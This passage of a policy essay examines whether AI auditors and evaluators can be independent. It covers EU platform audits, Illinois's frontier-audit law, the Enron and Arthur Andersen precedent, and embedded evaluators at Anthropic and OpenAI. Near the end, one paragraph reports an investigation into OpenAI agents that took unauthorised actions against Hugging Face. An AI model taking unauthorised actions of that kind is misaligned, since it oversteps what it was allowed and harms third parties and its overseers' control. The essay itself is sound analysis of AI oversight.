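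Unlike many employers in New York, all 19 platforms that were subject to an audit in the first round published a report at the end of 2024, according to DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025). Every report except Wikipedia's contained negative conclusions (Compact, 2026), so the auditors did not simply approve whatever their clients did. However, each report gives separate opinions on many obligations, and most of those opinions were favourable. KPMG (2026) calculates that the positive share rose from 72% in the first round to 79% in the second, which came out in late 2025, while the negative share fell from 11% to 6%. KPMG, which sells these audits, describes the change as steady improvement. Platforms may well have fixed faults that the first auditors found, but more lenient auditors or easier benchmarks would produce the same figures.

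The social network X is the closest case to pressure on an auditor. Its first auditor, FTI Consulting, gave negative opinions even on matters that the Commission was investigating. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) describes this as a break with a norm that EY, Deloitte and KPMG were trying to establish through an industry group. X appears to have changed auditors afterwards. The timing suggests a connection, but companies change auditors for many reasons, including price. The case does show that the Act leaves a platform free to replace a critical auditor.

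### Illinois and the frontier developers

Illinois has extended mandatory audits to frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, similar laws in California and New York State do not require audits.

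The audit duty applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, it starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies. Each year, the developer must hire an outside auditor to check whether it complies with the law's requirements for a safety framework, a public document on how the company manages risk. Since each developer writes its own framework, the auditor may largely be checking a company against its own promises, as Wilson's team did in its audit of pymetrics.

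DLA Piper (2026) reported in July that the Act requires the auditor to be independent, have appropriate experience and get access to all necessary materials. Guaranteed access would address a complaint made by at least half of the outside auditors in the 2021 survey, although the auditor must also follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules. The software distributor Carahsoft adds that the auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and that the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the audit. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

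Illinois has avoided two of New York City's mistakes. Revenue is much easier to verify than how heavily a manager relied on a score, and two state offices will receive the audits without having to search company websites for them. But the developer still chooses and pays its auditor, and a ban on financial interests would not normally cover the audit fee or the hope of being hired again. No one has yet carried out an audit under the Act.

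A proposal in Congress would go further on accreditation. According to DLA Piper, a bipartisan discussion draft of the "Great American AI Act" would have the federal government license and oversee the organisations that audit large frontier developers. Virginia has ordered its officials to study a similar scheme. Licensing would give the government some power over careless auditors, which neither New York City nor the 2022 study described in any detail. Under the federal draft, however, developers would still hire their own auditors.

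## Enron's auditor and the independence of AI auditors

American companies have long hired the firms that audit their accounts. The best-known failure of that arrangement is Enron, a Houston energy trading company that went bankrupt in December 2001. "Who Audits the Auditors?" names the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after the collapse, among its legal precedents, but does not mention Enron itself. Raji made the comparison with Enron in "Outsider Oversight", a paper from the summer of 2022 written with Peggy Xu, Colleen Honigsberg and Daniel Ho of Stanford University. That paper gives Enron only a few sentences, in a review of audits in fields as different as nursing homes, toys and organic food.

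### Enron and Arthur Andersen

The law required Enron to have an outside accounting firm check its annual accounts, so that investors did not have to take the company's word for them. Enron hired Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, including consulting. Investors relied on the audit, but Enron chose the auditor and could take away both kinds of work.

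An Andersen partner who refused to approve Enron's accounts therefore risked losing $52 million a year in fees. Enron could withdraw the consulting fees more easily than the audit fees, because a public company has to report dismissing its auditor, which can alarm investors, but can let a consulting contract lapse without telling anyone. For Andersen as a whole, $52 million was less than 1% of revenue, and far less than the firm lost by approving bad accounts, since its clients left and it all but closed in 2002. But the partners who handled the account depended on Enron far more than the firm did.

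Raji and colleagues write that the fees, together with Andersen's fear of losing a lucrative client, are "widely seen" as having contributed to accounting that overstated profits by $1.5 billion. A stronger claim would be hard to support, because Andersen's staff may also have misjudged some of Enron's complicated deals, and we can't separate bad judgement from the influence of fees using a single case.

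### What Congress changed in 2002

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers the firms that audit public companies, inspects their work and can fine or bar them. The Act also stops audit firms from selling their audit clients certain non-audit services, such as bookkeeping and the design of financial software, although they can sell tax advice if the client's audit committee approves. The partner who leads an audit must hand over after five years, but the firm can stay indefinitely.

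Congress also moved the choice of auditor from a company's managers to a committee of independent directors. This gave managers less control over the auditor, but the auditor still depends on the company for its income.

Of these reforms, the oversight board has the most encouraging evidence. One study that Raji and colleagues cite found that auditors the PCAOB could inspect did better work than those it could not, who mostly audited foreign companies. Another found that PCAOB inspections drove some of the weaker audit firms out of the market. The first result needs some caution because foreign and American audits also differ in other ways.

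The evidence for rotation is mixed. One study found few benefits from changing the lead partner, although companies corrected their past accounts more often in the two years after a change, perhaps because the new partner noticed errors the old one had missed. Rotation also means losing knowledge of the client. This loss could be serious in AI auditing, where, according to the same review, an auditor might need a long time just to understand how data on housing advertisements moves through a large platform.

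### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Like Andersen, a hired AI auditor has reason to please its client, which may hire it for the next audit and for consulting work. O'Neil worried about losing clients, and many of the auditors Schiff and colleagues interviewed hoped for consulting work.

Differing labels can hide this resemblance. "Outsider Oversight" classifies financial audits as third-party, but by the definitions in "Who Audits the Auditors?", Andersen was a second-party auditor because it worked under contract to Enron. The collapse is therefore a warning about contracted auditors and has little bearing on journalists or academics who audit a system without the company's involvement.

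Andersen also had a legal right to see its client's books and settled standards for accounting and auditing, both of which AI auditors mostly lacked in 2021. An AI auditor can therefore miss a serious fault even with no conflict of interest. A lenient AI auditor is also harder to catch, because nobody can point to the rule the auditor broke. But Andersen failed despite good access and detailed standards, so giving AI auditors both would probably not be enough.

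Enron's bankruptcy exposed its accounting, and investors who had lost money had reason to look for someone to blame. But a job applicant rejected by a biased tool may never learn that a tool was involved, so failed AI audits could go unnoticed for much longer than Andersen's did.

Financial auditors also need formal recognition before they can work, while AI auditors generally do not. Raji and colleagues compared ten schemes for outside audits or inspections in the United States. In six, the auditee chose and paid the auditor, who had to be accredited. In the other four, a public agency did the work. Accreditation had little support in the 2021 survey, but other industries seem to have treated it as a minimum requirement for letting companies choose their own auditors.

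### Evidence that payment affects findings

The best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group kept hiring its own auditors. For the other, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. They also sent technicians to repeat some measurements, and in the second year they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

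Auditors hired by the plants reported many readings just below the legal limit when the true emissions were higher. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Plants under this system then cut their emissions modestly, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, presumably because they could no longer count on a favourable report.

Raji and colleagues cite the trial as evidence for paying auditors from a common pool. The trial supports this, but its researchers changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked all at once, so it can't show how much the source of the money mattered. The repeat measurements may account for much of the effect by themselves, and they were possible because a second technician can measure pollution again. A second auditor could likewise recalculate a hiring tool's impact ratio, but couldn't check in the same way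 a judgement about whether an AI developer manages its risks well, so independent payment might matter more for such judgements.

Studies of other industries have found similar results. Car owners who can choose their inspector tend to choose lenient ones, and they are less likely to return to an emissions-testing station that has failed their car. In nearly 17,000 supplier audits, auditors were more lenient at sites they had inspected before. These studies did not assign auditors at random, but together with the Gujarat trial they make a fairly strong case that auditees should not choose their auditors.

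The evidence against non-audit services is weaker. Some of it fits the usual account of Enron. Emissions-testing stations with more to sell to drivers passed more cars that should have failed, and pay consultants recommended higher salaries for chief executives whose companies bought other services from them. But an Australian team found that accounting firms' expert reports on takeovers were no better or worse when the firms hoped to sell more work.

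In *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance*, Roberta Romano (2005) reviewed 25 studies of non-audit services. Most found no link with poorer audits, and she concluded that Congress had banned the services without good evidence. But researchers rarely see an auditor give way to a client, so they have to rely on indirect signs, such as later corrections to the accounts, and could miss a weak effect. Causholli and colleagues (2014) later found lower-quality audits where clients were willing to buy non-audit services from their auditor in future. This makes sense, since an auditor has more reason to be lenient when it still hopes to earn a fee than when the client has already paid it.

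### Who else could choose and pay the auditor

Raji and colleagues conclude that a regulator or an accreditation body should choose AI auditors, or that a central fund should pay them. They also want an oversight board, modelled partly on the PCAOB, that could set rules on rotation and non-audit services and discipline auditors. A fund alone would leave much of the problem in place if the auditee still chose the auditor, because the auditor would have the same reason to please it.

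Taking the choice of auditor away from companies has drawbacks. A regulator needs enough expertise to match auditors to complicated systems, and "Outsider Oversight" itself expresses doubt that government agencies have it. Companies would also pay for audits they did not want. Public companies spend an average of $2.2 million each to comply with Sarbanes-Oxley's financial reporting requirements, according to a study cited in the paper, and a broad audit of an AI system could be expensive for a start-up.

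Two more recent proposals concern general-purpose AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single body to accredit and fund evaluators. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that frontier AI developers pay into a common fund, starting with money from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. No developer would then pay its evaluator directly. But the same few companies would supply the whole budget, and unless the law required them to contribute, they could stop if they disliked the results.

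Paying auditors independently would not determine what they examine either. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that affect people most and protect AI companies more than the public. The pymetrics audit had a smaller version of this problem, since paying the auditors in advance did not widen its scope.

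### Evaluators inside the frontier developers

In September 2026 the heads of several frontier AI developers called for "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to that of its employees. Anthropic chose Faculty, the AI arm of the consultancy Accenture, as its first. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying for the work but said that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture was once Andersen's consulting business, but the two separated before Enron collapsed.

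OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman had promised in September.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve research organisations, has tried to set rules for this work. Transluce, a research group, founded and chairs the Forum. Its *Governance* page dates the Forum's standard for independent evaluations, AEF-1, to 4 December 2025. On 18 September 2026 the Forum followed the standard with an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. The letter's more than 100 signatories included Buolamwini, Ho and Chowdhury.

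Under the letter's conditions, a frontier developer may not own or govern its evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make payment depend on the findings. The ban on other business is broader than the one in Sarbanes-Oxley, which covers only certain services. The conditions also include the same level of access as highly privileged employees, protection from retaliation, and funding that continues even if the findings are unflattering. These conditions would address much of what went wrong at Enron. But they allow a developer to choose and pay its evaluator, and the letter does not specify who would enforce them.

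The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman thinks the Forum's members are themselves too close to the industry. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces how wealthy investors in AI companies also fund charities that support evaluators, and how staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Many of these charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it does the most good and has spent heavily on AI safety. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if oil companies' investors paid for environmental inspections through a charity.

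People involved in the project responded by pointing him to AEF-1, and on 3 December he published a detailed criticism of it. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) objects mainly to a checklist question about whether evaluation staff work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation. The question misses people who have just left the company or are about to join it. By comparison, the journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months.

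One of his examples is the evaluation group METR's assessment of Anthropic. One evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, but METR could still answer "No" to the question about employment. Sarbanes-Oxley is stricter about a related conflict. It bars an accounting firm from auditing a company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit for that firm during the previous year.

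In METR's defence, Bak-Coleman's link for this example leads to the disclosures in METR's own report. A general clause in AEF-1 also requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts, so a conscientious evaluator would mention a job offer. The narrow question mainly helps evaluators who don't want to disclose one.

Bak-Coleman also points to Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors. Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor, invested in Goodfire in April 2025. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but would not prevent it from assessing OpenAI. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

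His posts document relationships but no case in which one changed a finding. The direction of any bias is also harder to guess than it was with Andersen, which could gain only by being lenient. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some evaluators have come under attack for their ties to effective altruism. An evaluator whose funders fear an AI catastrophe might exaggerate a danger, while one who hopes for a job at the developer might play it down. Bak-Coleman argues that the appearance of independence matters too. METR partly agrees in its own policy, which considers whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details of a conflict would trust the assessment materially less.

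### Control over what evaluators publish

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September 2026 that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" days later. Yet both companies sought significant control over publication in their talks with evaluators, according to two unnamed people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). The companies discussed having employees watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once, because they feared that evaluators could take trade secrets to competitors.

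Both companies still wanted strict control on 5 October, the two people said, though Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Stan (2026) reports the companies' responses in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, findings and publications, but that it kept a right to review and approve new evaluators' reports while those evaluators learned how its models work. OpenAI said that it did not seek to approve whole reports, that it usually removed confidential details, and that evaluators could disclose when the cuts were large.

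Anthropic concedes a good deal in its answer, because a new evaluator is in the weakest position to resist a request for changes. OpenAI's practice is easier to defend, but a person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that information developers consider secret can overlap with information needed to judge a model's risk. When the two overlap, a company that decides what is confidential can remove part of the evidence for an unwelcome conclusion without changing the conclusion.

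In August 2026 METR and another research group, Redwood Research, reported on OpenAI agents that had taken unauthorised actions against the AI platform Hugging Face. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), the investigators spent six days at OpenAI and saw more than a thousand logs. OpenAI could remove non-public information, and the investigators changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after the company commented. They said that, apart from cuts identified in the report, they had left out nothing relevant to their conclusions. Readers of the report have to trust the investigators on this, but readers of HireVue's audit had no such statement.

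The Forum's letter would allow developers only time-limited redactions, to protect a few interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property. "Outsider Oversight" had proposed a system more like the financial one, in which auditors would register every report in a central database. The public, or people who passed a vetting process, could read at least a summary, and regulators could see more. The PCAOB makes a similar compromise, since it does not publish the defects it finds in an audit firm if the firm fixes them within 12 months. With such a register, a developer could still object that a report would reveal trade secrets, but it would have to make its case to someone other than the evaluator it might hire again.
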